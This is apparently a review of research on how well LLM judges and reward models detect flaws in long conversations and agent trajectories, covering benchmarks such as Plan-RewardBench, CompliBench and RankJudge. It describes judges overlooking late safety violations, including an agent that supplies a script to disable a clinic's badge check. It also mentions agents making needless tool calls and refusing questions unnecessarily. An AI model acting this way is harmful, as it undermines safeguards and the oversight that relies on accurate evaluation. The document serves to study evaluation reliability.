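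The test also resembles a long chat less than its name suggests, because only the response grew while the history remained a single instruction. The two versions were identical apart from one passage, whereas real candidate replies differ throughout. Content wasn't fully controlled across lengths either, because Gemini wrote a separate response for each length instead of extending the same one.

### The same error costs fewer points in a longer text

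An evaluator can notice an error in a long text and still give it little weight. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to rate how similar two documents were in meaning, from 0 to 100. The documents were Wikipedia passages of 1 to 19 sentences, identical except for one sentence in which the researchers had added "not", swapped "and" with "or", or replaced a name. The models included GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 Sonnet.

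All seven models gave higher scores as the documents got longer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave pairs made up of a single sentence and its negation an average score of 52. When the documents had 15 to 19 sentences and only one sentence was negated, it scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or more. GPT-4o gave lower scores, averaging 18 for the single-sentence pairs and scoring only 16% of the long pairs at 90 or more.

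Higher scores for longer documents aren't necessarily mistakes. If similarity were just the share of unchanged sentences, a document of k sentences would score

100 × (k − 1) / k

which is 50 for two sentences and about 95 for 19. For a judge that grades responses separately, however, the shrinking penalty is a problem. A five-point penalty out of 100 is half a point on a scale from 1 to 10, so rounding may give the damaged response and the original the same grade. Huang and colleagues count such ties as wrong in their main benchmark. If GPT-4o graded the responses separately in the needle test, it could have lost accuracy on long responses without overlooking more errors.

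GPT-4o and Gemma 4 penalised a change more when it came early, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points respectively, and did so even in documents of five or fewer sentences. For the other five models, the difference was about one point at most when the surrounding text was the original. Because the effect appears in such short documents, Aksoy and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much weight a judge gives to a difference, and that its cause is different from that of "lost in the middle".

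### Taking text away, or adding more to search

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) includes a test that works in reverse, cutting away the text around 36 real errors from scientific papers. Models looked for each error first in the full paper, which could be as long as 140,000 characters, and then on just the page that contained it. o3's recall (the share of the errors it found) was 8.5 percentage points higher on the single page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick gained about two points, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B hardly changed. A gain of 8.5 points is only about three of the 36 errors, so this is weak evidence for a modest effect. The researchers also excluded errors that spanned several sections, where the rest of the paper would have helped.

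In *PlaylistEval*, Islam and Song (2026) wrote answers to questions about collections of videos and planted visual errors in some of them. A judge then had to pick the better of two answers. It always received 128 frames, but its accuracy fell steadily as the collection grew from 1 hour to 100 hours. Choosing frames by their similarity to the question recovered up to 10.5 points, but the best search method found the right segments only 37.9% of the time. A judge that reads retrieved excerpts of a long chat could similarly fail because the search missed the important message, even if it reads the excerpts well.

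### Decision models on longer inputs

Decision models, which Subramanian also ran on Long-RewardBench, choose from a fixed set of answers, so they can't fail by writing an unreadable verdict. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, Jev, on LongBench, a set of tasks based on long texts. Jev's accuracy was 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% at around 20,000. Two generative models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens. But LongBench's long and short inputs come with different questions, so some of Jev's 19-point drop may come from harder questions.

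Two other tests, BABILong and NoLiMa-MC, are closer to a controlled experiment because they hide the relevant facts in irrelevant text and set the total length, here to 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. All three models again got worse as the input grew. For one BABILong task, Duan and colleagues also divided the possible positions of the sentence that held the answer into five equal zones. All three models did worst when the sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%. GPT-4o had shown the same weakness with planted errors.

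In these tests, the model answers a question from the text rather than choosing between two responses. Someone judging the two recipes in the peanut allergy example has to find the allergy and then recognise that satay sauce conflicts with it. The results suggest that finding the allergy gets harder as the text grows, but the tests don't measure the comparison that follows or how often a preference depends on a distant fact.

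### Planted errors in conversations

For *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 318 customer-service conversations, averaging 16.6 turns, in which the agent was supposed to follow a company's rules. To plant violations at known turns, they secretly replaced some of the agent's rules with incompatible ones. They kept only replacements that led to violations another judge had missed, so the violations are harder to spot than a random selection would be. The judges being tested read each conversation with the correct rules. For each turn, they had to name the rule that applied and say whether the agent had broken it.

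Gemini 3 Pro caught 91% to 95% of the violations, depending on the industry, and GPT-5 caught 78% to 84%. Far fewer conversations were right from start to finish: 49% to 57% for Gemini and 28% to 47% for GPT-5. That second measure gets harder with length even if the judge doesn't get worse. A judge that is right on 96% of turns, with independent errors, gets every turn right in about half of 17-turn conversations but only a fifth of 40-turn ones. (Real errors seem to cluster. If Gemini's had been independent, it would have got at most about 30% of the healthcare conversations fully right, and it got 57%.)

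Yang and colleagues also tested nine reward models on the simpler question of whether each turn broke a rule. The best results were only about 60% on compliant turns and 50% on violations. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models did badly because they were trained on single-turn preferences. For the scalar models, the scoring method may also have contributed. It counted a positive score as compliant and a negative one as a violation, but Bradley-Terry training gives zero no special meaning. A fairer test would compare the scores of a faulty reply and a compliant one after the same history.

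*CompliBench* doesn't vary the length of the conversations, so it can't show whether these judges would do better on shorter ones. For the peanut allergy example, a controlled test would keep the allergy message, the dinner request and both recipes fixed, and add more and more unrelated turns between the message and the request. It would also need a control in which the user never mentions the allergy, to check that the evaluator is using the history. No test of this kind seems to have been published for reward models or for judges that compare replies. The nearest equivalent is *The Oversight Gap* (2026), where two of seven models that were nearly perfect on short agent sessions did barely better than chance on long ones.

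## Accuracy on recorded agent trajectories

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software tools, such as a search engine or an online shop. Its trajectory records the user's messages, the tool calls, their results and the agent's replies, so it gets long without anyone adding filler. If the user with the peanut allergy asks an agent to plan the dinner and order the ingredients, the trajectory might include several pages of recipes, a failed payment and a change of menu.

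Recorded agent trajectories are the closest large body of evidence to long conversations, and researchers have labeled several thousand of them. As in long conversations, later steps depend on earlier ones, and users change their requests partway through. However, tool output makes up much of the text, and the user may write only a few messages.

### How Plan-RewardBench pairs trajectories

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair have the same task and the same tools, and the evaluator has to pick the better one. The pairs fall into four families:

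- **Complex planning:** the agent has to break a request into steps and carry them out.
- **Error recovery:** a tool fails or returns nothing useful, and the agent has to find another way.
- **Tool irrelevance:** none of the tools can help, so the agent should answer directly or admit that it can't do the task.
- **Safety refusal:** the agent should refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

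| Set | Pairs | Mean tokens (better / worse) | Longest (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, single-turn, easy | 144 | 1,186 / 1,247 | 1,383 / 1,527 |
| Planning, single-turn, hard | 158 | 4,340 / 4,355 | 17,847 / 17,762 |
| Planning, multi-turn, easy | 109 | 3,405 / 3,431 | 5,645 / 5,671 |
| Planning, multi-turn, hard | 73 | 6,523 / 6,554 | 17,088 / 17,059 |
| Error recovery | 361 | 4,545 / 4,462 | 17,216 / 29,622 |
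| Tool irrelevance | 275 | 1,363 / 1,358 | 5,381 / 5,010 |
| Safety refusal | 51 | 1,219 / 2,233 | 10,880 / 10,983 |

About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary runs by a range of models, including the models' own mistakes. Another 8% contain errors that the researchers inserted by rule, such as a dropped constraint, a wrong budget or a failed call repeated unchanged. For the remaining 22%, a language model lightly edited a good trajectory, changing the agent's text but not the tool calls or their results.

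The two trajectories in a pair can differ very little. In one example, the user asks for the sum of 5, 10 and 15 and then for the solution of an equation that uses the total. Both agents answer correctly, but one is worse because it calculates the sum a second time. An evaluator that doesn't penalize the repeated calculation has to guess which trajectory is better.

Language models also supplied the labels. A panel of three LLM judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues took the median. They sent disagreements to a further review and discarded the cases that remained unclear. A judge then compared the two trajectories in each pair directly, and they kept the pair only if the judge confirmed the label. If LLM judges become less reliable on long trajectories, the labels for long pairs may be less reliable too, and some of the apparent errors on those pairs could be correct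 judgments.

Two people checked 291 of the pairs by choosing the better trajectory independently. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between the two people was 0.86 for safety, 0.81 for tool irrelevance, 0.75 for error recovery and 0.71 for planning. If chance agreement is 50%, they agreed on about 93% of the safety pairs and 85% of the planning pairs. So people can usually see which trajectory is better, but the paper doesn't report how often these two agreed with the panel's label.

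### Evaluators that reach about 70%

Wang and colleagues ran prompted judges and generative reward models on each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the two results. Scalar reward models scored each trajectory separately. The table shows preference accuracy in percent for some of the 21 evaluators.

| Evaluator | Single, easy | Single, hard | Multi, easy | Multi, hard | Recovery | Tools | Safety | Average |
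|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (judge) | 84.6 | 74.7 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 55.9 | 70.0 |
| INF-ORM-70B (scalar) | 79.9 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (judge) | 81.1 | 67.3 | 66.4 | 47.5 | 67.3 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 (judge) | 83.9 | 62.2 | 64.0 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 64.9 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 61.4 | 75.4 | 65.5 | 56.9 | 66.5 |
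| RRM-32B (generative) | 75.2 | 70.8 | 68.5 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 66.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (judge) | 73.0 | 49.1 | 66.8 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 52.6 | 78.6 | 61.1 |

Qwen-Plus has the highest average, at 69.96%, followed by the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 69.21%. INF-ORM scored far higher on the short pairs of RewardBench. The averages give each of the seven sets equal weight, so the 51 safety pairs count as much as the 361 recovery pairs. Weighting by the number of pairs gives about 71.3% for Qwen-Plus and 70.2% for INF-ORM, a difference still too small to show which is more accurate.

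GPT-5 scored 63.99% on easy multi-turn planning and 45.82% on the hard version. With only 73 hard pairs, 45.82% can't be distinguished from guessing, but a drop of 18 points would rarely arise by chance. Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi-K2-Thinking dropped by about as much. Length may explain these drops, since the hard trajectories are nearly twice as long as the easy ones, but so may constraint complexity, which Wang and colleagues used to sort planning tasks into easy and hard. Qwen-Plus's accuracy didn't drop, so comparing two trajectories of about 6,500 tokens each doesn't reduce every judge's accuracy.

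GPT-5 may also have been judging its own text, since it wrote some of the light edits. Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-R1 generated trajectories for the benchmark and then served as judges. Wang and colleagues kept the models that labeled the pairs separate from those that generated trajectories, but didn't do the same for the evaluators under test. It's unclear whether this overlap raised or lowered the scores.

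### The fall above 32,000 tokens

Wang and colleagues also sorted the results by input length for five prompted judges and three scalar reward models. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. It fell more steeply for the prompted judges than for the scalar models. The researchers suggest this is probably because the prompted judges read both trajectories at once.

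The lengths in the first table make the last part of this curve doubtful. The longest trajectory in the benchmark is 29,622 tokens, including tool descriptions, so the top bin, above 32,000 tokens, can contain only pairs whose two trajectories add up to more than 32,000.

Of the seven sets, only error recovery and the two hard planning sets could contain such a pair. The longest better trajectory and the longest worse one total about 34,000 tokens in one hard planning set and 35,600 in the other. Such a pair would therefore need two trajectories close to the maximum length, but the average pair totals 13,100 tokens in the multi-turn set and 8,700 in the single-turn set. The average error recovery pair totals about 9,000.

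The paper gives no counts for the bins, but the top bin probably holds very few pairs. If it held ten, a judge with a true accuracy of 65% would score below 50% about one time in ten. Several judges could also fall below 50% at once, since they are all tested on the same pairs.

The mix of tasks also changes with length, as it does in Long-RewardBench. Most pairs under 4,000 tokens come from tool irrelevance and easy single-turn planning, two sets on which GPT-5 averages 76.8%. It averages 59.1% on the three sets that can reach 32,000 tokens. GPT-5's accuracy would therefore appear to fall by almost 18 points with length even if length had no effect within any set. Qwen-Max, which is also in the length analysis, averages 70.4% and 68.1% on the same two groups of sets, so the mix explains little of its decline.

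Position bias is another possible cause. Tang and colleagues swapped the order of the candidates on MemoryRewardBench and found that most models in this test became markedly inconsistent above 32,000 tokens. Only GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen2.5-72B stayed fairly consistent. Wang and colleagues averaged results over the two orders, so growing position bias would pull their accuracy down towards chance but not below it. Unreadable verdicts could push it below chance.

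The scalar models' gentler slope is also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues may have sorted those results by the combined length of the pair. If so, a scalar model in the top bin often read only about 16,000 tokens at a time.

### Old plans and late violations

Some of the errors that Wang and colleagues describe depend on the history. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often preferred an agent that carried out the original plan well to one that followed the new instructions. In the dinner example, such a judge would reward an agent for ordering everything on the first menu after the user had switched to another.

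Judges also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end of a long run of helpful behaviour, a pattern the paper calls "compliance inertia". In one pair, an agent has been helping with a problem at a clinic whose check-in kiosks require a supervisor to swipe a badge every 60 seconds. In the fourth user turn, after 37 messages, tool calls and results, the user asks for a script to switch off the badge check for half an hour. One candidate response refuses and suggests asking for an emergency exception, while the other provides the script.

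These two candidates share the same long history and differ only in the final reply, as in the original peanut allergy example. But here an evaluator could pick the better reply from the last request alone, and the history may mislead the evaluator by making the agent look trustworthy.

In both kinds of error, the judge gives too much weight to the earlier part of the conversation. This differs from missing a fact buried in a long text, so better search wouldn't necessarily fix it. Wang and colleagues don't report how often either error occurred or whether it became more common as trajectories grew.

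Two other errors depend less on history. Judges favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly, and they gave credit for retrying a failed call even when nothing had changed. Long trajectories may offer more chances for both errors because they usually contain more tool calls.

### Choosing the best of four attempts

An evaluator with 70% accuracy can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had one agent, built on Qwen3-32B, make four attempts at each task in BFCL v4, a benchmark for calling software functions. Each evaluator picked one attempt per task, and BFCL's scoring program graded it.

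| Method of choosing | Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench | BFCL score |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | – | 48.71 |
| Random attempt | – | 49.32 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 50.67 | 49.41 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 66.46 | 52.13 |
| RRM-32B | 66.45 | 52.35 |
| Qwen-Max | 68.92 | 54.19 |
| Qwen-Plus | 69.96 | 55.14 |
| Best possible choice | – | 61.47 |

Qwen-Plus raised the score from 48.71 to 55.14. It achieved nearly half of the improvement over random choice that a perfect evaluator would have. Skywork-Reward-V2 achieved less than a quarter, although its preference accuracy was only 3.5 points lower. Small differences in accuracy may therefore have a large effect in practice, but five evaluators and one agent are too few to establish a reliable relationship. The experiment also doesn't separate short tasks from long ones.

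Ranking agents may require a more accurate judge than choosing among attempts. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers 931 trajectories of agents operating phone apps. The best judges were right up to 90.9% of the time about whether the agent had succeeded. According to the paper, a judge that gets even 10% to 15% of trajectories wrong can substantially change which agents rank highest.

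### Step-by-step labels from people

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels instead of the language-model labels that Plan-RewardBench relies on. For each of its 1,000 trajectories, two experts labeled every agent step as correct, neutral or wrong. They agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps. Fan and colleagues then had 20 models read each trajectory and label its steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly. It identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of the trajectories.

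Fan and colleagues also looked at the longest quarter of the trajectories in each of the benchmark's four datasets. Step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower on these, depending on the model, and accuracy on the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Gemini 3 Flash lost fairly little accuracy with reasoning but a lot without it. They suggest that reasoning may help a judge handle long trajectories.

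These drops appear at modest lengths. In HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several searches, only about a third of the trajectories have four or more steps, so most of the longest quarter must have between four and seven. Seven steps are unlikely to be too many for a current model to handle, so something else about the longer trajectories probably makes them harder.

One possible explanation for the lower accuracy on longer runs is that they contain more errors. Failed HotpotQA runs average 5.2 steps and successful ones 2.7, and 64.6% of the steps in failed runs are wrong, compared with 14.0% in successful runs. The longest quarter of runs therefore probably contains far more wrong steps. Fan and colleagues also found that judges call too many steps correct, which would lower their accuracy on longer runs even if length did not make errors harder to detect.

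### Finding the step that went wrong

Several benchmarks test whether a model can find the one step that caused an agent to fail. *DeFA* (2026) tested a method using GLM-5.2 on Who&When, a set of failed agent runs. The method found the exact step in 45.8% of trajectories with 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130.

Guessing succeeds less often on longer trajectories, which may explain this apparently severe loss. A random choice is right 3% to 9% of the time in trajectories of 11 to 32 steps, and 0.8% to 3% of the time in those of 33 to 130, so the method may not have become worse relative to guessing. Preference accuracy doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is the same at any length. The lower chance level probably also accounts for part of the larger drop on first errors in AgentProcessBench.

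The task remains difficult even when near misses receive credit. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) has much longer trajectories, with median lengths from 51 to 257.5 steps depending on the source. Accepting any answer within five steps of the correct one would cover about a fifth of a 51-step trajectory but only 4% of a 257-step one.

The evidence is mixed. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports no clear relationship between length in tokens and the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of automatically generated failure trajectories. But only 31 of those trajectories were longer than 2,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about long inputs. On a set of hand-crafted cases, the very long trajectories were particularly difficult.

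*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 recorded agent trajectories with 841 errors. Some of the trajectories are too long to fit in the context windows of the models tested. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% on a combined measure of naming each error's type and finding its location.

### How much of the trajectory to give the judge

Developers can shorten the judge's input by leaving out parts of the trajectory. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites, labeled by experts. The paper's own judge reads the agent's actions and reasoning but only the final web page. When GPT-4o was the judge, experts also labeled as successful 69.8% of the runs it called successful.

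They also varied the input while keeping the trajectories the same, which is a cleaner comparison than sorting trajectories by length. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had to decide whether the agent had succeeded and whether it had got stuck repeating itself. Without the final page, it caught 59.1% of the runs with repetition. Adding a text version of the page reduced this to 46.4%, and adding both the text and a screenshot reduced it to 16.8%. The judge also raised fewer false alarms with both, so part of the drop came from flagging repetition less readily. The extra material raised the share of successful runs it recognised from 73.9% to 81.7%.

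The final page helps in deciding whether a task succeeded but gives little evidence of whether the agent kept repeating the same actions. Extra input therefore seems to help when it is relevant to the question and distract otherwise, at least for this small model from 2024.

Cutting too much of a trajectory can make an error impossible to detect. In Mohammadi's customer-support test, a judge that received only the request and the final reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

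## Accuracy on pairs of whole conversations with a known flaw

An evaluator that compares two whole conversations has to check their turns against one another, because some mistakes don't show in any single turn.

Suppose the user with the peanut allergy plans a week of dinners with a chatbot. In turn two the chatbot warns that a curry paste contains peanuts, but in turn six it recommends the same paste as safe. Or the user asks at the start for recipes that take under half an hour, and in turn seven the chatbot suggests one that takes two hours. A third kind of mistake is failing to ask for clarification. After seeing a list of dinners and a list of desserts, the user writes "change the second one", and the chatbot changes a dinner without asking which list the user meant.

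Strong judges do lose track of conversations in this way. Yang and colleagues examined GPT-5's errors on CompliBench, their test of customer-service conversations, and found that about 64% came from matching a turn to the wrong rule, often one for a different stage of the call. In one case, a customer had already asked for documents by email, so the agent skipped the question about email or text message, and GPT-5 marked the omission as a violation. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found in *Catching One in Five* that the built-in judge of a food-ordering agent reliably caught errors within one turn but missed those that involved several turns, such as a wrong record of the customer's cart.

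Even experts can find it hard to decide afterwards which turn went wrong, which is another reason to plant the flaw. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of chatbots in crisis support, agreement between clinicians' labels had a kappa of 0.64 for the final turn but only about 0.03, barely better than chance, for individual turns, and the researchers withdrew their analysis of decline over turns.

### How RankJudge builds a pair

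Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, tested 21 prompted judges on pairs of whole conversations, planting a single flawed reply in one conversation of each pair. The flaw is one of seven types. Both conversations are about the same document, which is a machine learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. (A different Tang and colleagues built Long-RewardBench.)

| Flaw | What the chatbot does | Pairs generated | Pairs kept |
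|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | contradicts its own earlier, correct claim | 132 | 88 |
| Forgotten instruction | breaks a limit the user set early on | 147 | 79 |
| Missed clarification | answers an ambiguous question without asking | 231 | 103 |
| Evasion | sounds informative but avoids the central point | 165 | 108 |
| Disorganised answer | buries the key fact among lesser ones | 174 | 30 |
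| Fabricated answer | invents what the document doesn't contain | 180 | 104 |
| Unnecessary refusal | declines a question the document answers | 171 | 140 |

For each pair, a program randomly picked a flaw and a type of user, such as a sceptic or someone who confidently gets facts wrong. GPT-5.5 then planned both conversations turn by turn and wrote them out. The flawed reply had to match the others in tone and length. In the better conversation, the user creates the same opportunity for the flaw, but the chatbot handles it properly. For example, if the flaw is a fabricated answer, both users ask a question whose answer isn't in the document, and only the chatbot in the better conversation admits that the answer isn't there.

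Huang and colleagues' needle test used two copies of one response that differed in a single passage. Tang and colleagues avoided this design because a judge could find the flaw just by comparing the copies. Their method is closer to real use, but the two conversations differ in many ways besides the flaw, so the label is right only if they are otherwise about equally good.

### Naming the conversation, the turn and the flaw

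For example, a doctor asks a chatbot about a drug trial and tells it in turn one to cover only the results for adults. The next three replies do so. In turn five the doctor asks about side effects, and the chatbot gives an answer that is accurate but includes figures for children. In the other conversation, a doctor sets the same limit and the chatbot follows it throughout.

The judge receives both conversations, the document and the definitions of the seven flaws. It is also told that the worse conversation has exactly one bad reply, which a judge in ordinary use wouldn't know. To get any credit, it has to choose the second conversation, identify turn five of the first as the bad reply and classify the flaw as a forgotten instruction.

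If a conversation has R turns, a judge that guesses all three answers succeeds with probability

1/2 × 1/R × 1/7 = 1 / (14R)

which is about 1.4% for five turns.

In an example about Monsanto's 2010 annual report, the flaw is an evasive second reply. Of the 21 judges, 17 chose the better conversation, but four of them blamed the wrong turn, so only 13 earned credit under the strict rule.

Most of the seven flaws don't require much memory of the conversation. A judge can detect an unnecessary refusal, for example, from one question, one reply and the document. Only self-contradictions and forgotten instructions always depend on an earlier turn, and they make up 167 of the 652 pairs, or 26%. Judges did worst on two other flaws, missed clarifications and disorganised answers, and best on refusals and fabrications. RankJudge therefore mainly tests how carefully a judge reads each turn against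 a source.

### From 1,200 pairs to 652

GPT-5.5 also checked the pairs, knowing the intended answer. It first removed six pairs whose plans made no sense for the chosen user or document. It then removed 163 in which the flaw was missing from the planned turn or also appeared elsewhere. In 130 of these, the intended flaw was a disorganised answer, which was often too mild to count. Finally, GPT-5.5 split every reply except the flawed one into single factual claims and looked for each claim in the document. This removed another 210 pairs and left 821.

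Tang and colleagues then dropped 118 pairs that all 21 judges got right or all got wrong, since such pairs can't help rank judges. They read 120 of the remaining pairs themselves and discarded 17 as mislabelled or ambiguous. Finally, they cut the hardest 5%, another 34 pairs, because the bad labels they had found were concentrated among the hardest pairs.

They also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on pairs grouped by difficulty. It scored less than half as high when trained on the hardest fifth as when trained on the easiest 60%. They take this as further evidence of bad labels, though a small model might learn little from very hard pairs even if every label were correct.

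Some bad labels probably remain. If the 120 pairs were a fair sample, as the main text says, about 80 of the 583 pairs that nobody read were also faulty. The final cut removed at most 34 of them, so around 50 would remain among the 652. The estimate would be lower if the readers focused on suspicious pairs, as the paper's appendix suggests.

The missed-clarification pairs look the least reliable. Of the 178 that passed the automatic checks, 75 were later dropped: 41 because the judges were unanimous, 11 after the human reading and 23 because they were too hard. Weak judges rarely named this flaw, so the judges were probably unanimously wrong on most of the 41. Whether a question is ambiguous enough to need clarifying is partly subjective, and a judge's score on these pairs may reflect how closely its judgments of ambiguity match GPT-5.5's.

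### A rating for each judge and each pair

Tang and colleagues report Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess, instead of percentages. They treat each judgment as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations. The judge wins if all three of its answers are right, and the pair wins otherwise. The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the training of reward models:

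P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) / 400))

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1959, and gpt-oss-20b had the lowest, 762. The median rating was 849 for pairs where the flaw was an unnecessary refusal and 1525 for pairs where it was a missed clarification.

| Judge | Elo | Implied success, typical refusal | Implied success, typical missed clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
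| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 99.7% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1713 | 99% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 | 99% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1342 | 94% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 867 | 53% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 1% |

These percentages assume that every judge finds the same pairs hard, which is only roughly true. They are also for the strict three-part test. The leaderboard doesn't give preference accuracy, so the results can't be compared with the 70% that the best evaluators reached on Plan-RewardBench.

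The differences in the middle of the table are less certain than those at the ends. The judges in third to ninth place are within 93 points of each other, and each rating is uncertain by about 50 points either way. All the judges date from spring 2026 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger models.

### The advantage of having written the test

GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations, and it also ranked second as a judge. To see how much this helped GPT-5.5, Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set. On that set, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was first on both sets.

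The paper calls this self-preference, but GPT-5.5 wrote both conversations in each pair, so a preference for its own style can't explain why it did well. The more likely reason is that it judges evasive or disorganised replies by the same standard it used to write them. The second set has only 107 usable pairs, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but chance seems unlikely to fully explain Opus 4.7's rise past eight other judges.

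Anyone using a benchmark of this kind should disregard the score of the model that generated it, but can still compare the other judges with one another.

### Weaker judges call most flaws evasion

The weaker a judge was, the more often it gave "evasion" as the flaw. Evasion is the correct answer for about 17% of the pairs, but judges at the bottom of the leaderboard overused it by up to 41.6 percentage points, choosing it for more than half of all pairs. They named missed clarifications and unnecessary refusals far too rarely. Gemini 3.1 Pro named each flaw at a rate within two percentage points of its true share.

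The habit can help a weak judge on some pairs. In the Monsanto example, the flaw was evasion, and gpt-oss-20b earned full credit while GPT-5.5 chose the wrong conversation. In another example, about a machine learning paper, the chatbot says it can't determine something that the paper plainly states. gpt-oss-20b found the right conversation and the right turn but labeled the refusal as evasion, so it earned no credit.

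The stronger judges are better at locating the flaw as well as at naming its type. Tang and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard ratings without the flaw type, giving credit for identifying the right conversation and turn. The gaps between judges shrank, but their order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

### Four new prompts for Claude Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Tang and colleagues studied its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the prompt to try to improve its accuracy. One added hints about flaws that are easy to confuse with evasion, another made the judge compare several candidate flaws before choosing, a third added decision rules, and the fourth required answers to five diagnostic questions. With each new prompt, Opus 4.7 was still less accurate than Sonnet 4.6 and the older Opus 4.6 were with the original prompt.

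Tang and colleagues conclude that prompting can't close a gap in capability, but their own explanation for the gap is that Opus 4.7 reasoned too briefly. The model sets its own reasoning length and averaged only 549 tokens per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They left every judge's reasoning at the provider's default, so a higher setting might have helped where the prompts did not. However, longer reasoning doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, since several judges in the middle of the ranking wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens per pair.

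### Short conversations, with no results by length

The number of turns is a setting in RankJudge's prompts, but the paper doesn't say which values Tang and colleagues used. The one pair printed in full has three turns per conversation and about 500 words in total. The prompts limit replies to two to five sentences, so the document probably makes up most of what a judge reads. The fine-tuning experiment allowed at most 16,384 tokens of input.

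RankJudge shows that judging whole conversations separates strong judges from weak ones. It does not report accuracy by number of turns, length or position of the flawed turn, so it does not show that judges get worse as conversations grow.

A researcher could use the same generator to test this by planting one type of flaw in conversations of three, ten and thirty turns about the same documents. They would need to score the choice of conversation separately, because the chance of guessing all three answers correctly falls from 2.4% at three turns to 0.24% at thirty.

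### Other tests built from conversations

No other benchmark of paired whole conversations with planted flaws seems to report accuracy by number of turns. *ObjexMT* (2025) reports accuracy by conversation length, but for a different task, in which the judge reads a conversation where a user tries to get around a chatbot's safety rules and must state the user's real aim. Accuracy was higher for longer conversations. That makes sense, because each message adds evidence of the user's aim, whereas a longer conversation doesn't make a single planted flaw easier to see. The longest quarter of conversations also starts at only 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens. *InterMT* (2025), which uses human labels and conversations that mix text with images, also found that accuracy on a given turn improved with the number of preceding turns.

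Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, tested reward models on a much longer relationship between a user and a counsellor. They built 6,948 pairs of replies from 118 courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, each with six sessions. The better reply in each pair is the counsellor's own, from the original case. A language model wrote the worse one, giving it a subtle fault from a list of 21 complaints that therapy clients make, such as not being listened to. In a sample of 200 pairs, three practitioners each preferred the counsellor's reply 86% to 94% of the time.

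The evaluator receives a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest few turns, rather than the six full sessions. A pair from session six therefore has more history behind it than one from session one, but the evaluator may not have much more text to read. The evaluator could also score well by recognising a difference in style, because the better reply always comes from the original case and the worse one always comes from a language model prompted to write it badly.

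Some reward models perform poorly even without long histories. In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025), several did no better than random on a multi-turn benchmark, and a few did worse. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) used human labels on generated conversations in several languages and found that leading LLM judges didn't reliably detect a lack of empathy, common sense or relevance.

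Training data may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues point out that the usual preference datasets contain mostly single exchanges, or conversations that differ only in the last turn. A reward model trained on them gets little practice at finding faults that are spread over a conversation. Their method, MUSIC, produces such practice material automatically:

1. It takes the opening turns of an existing conversation and makes two copies.
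2. Gemini 1.5 Pro continues both copies for up to five turns, playing the user and the assistant.
3. In one copy, the assistant secretly receives an altered version of each user message, so its reply fits the real message less well.
4. The record keeps the real message, and the result is a conversation with a weakness in every new turn.

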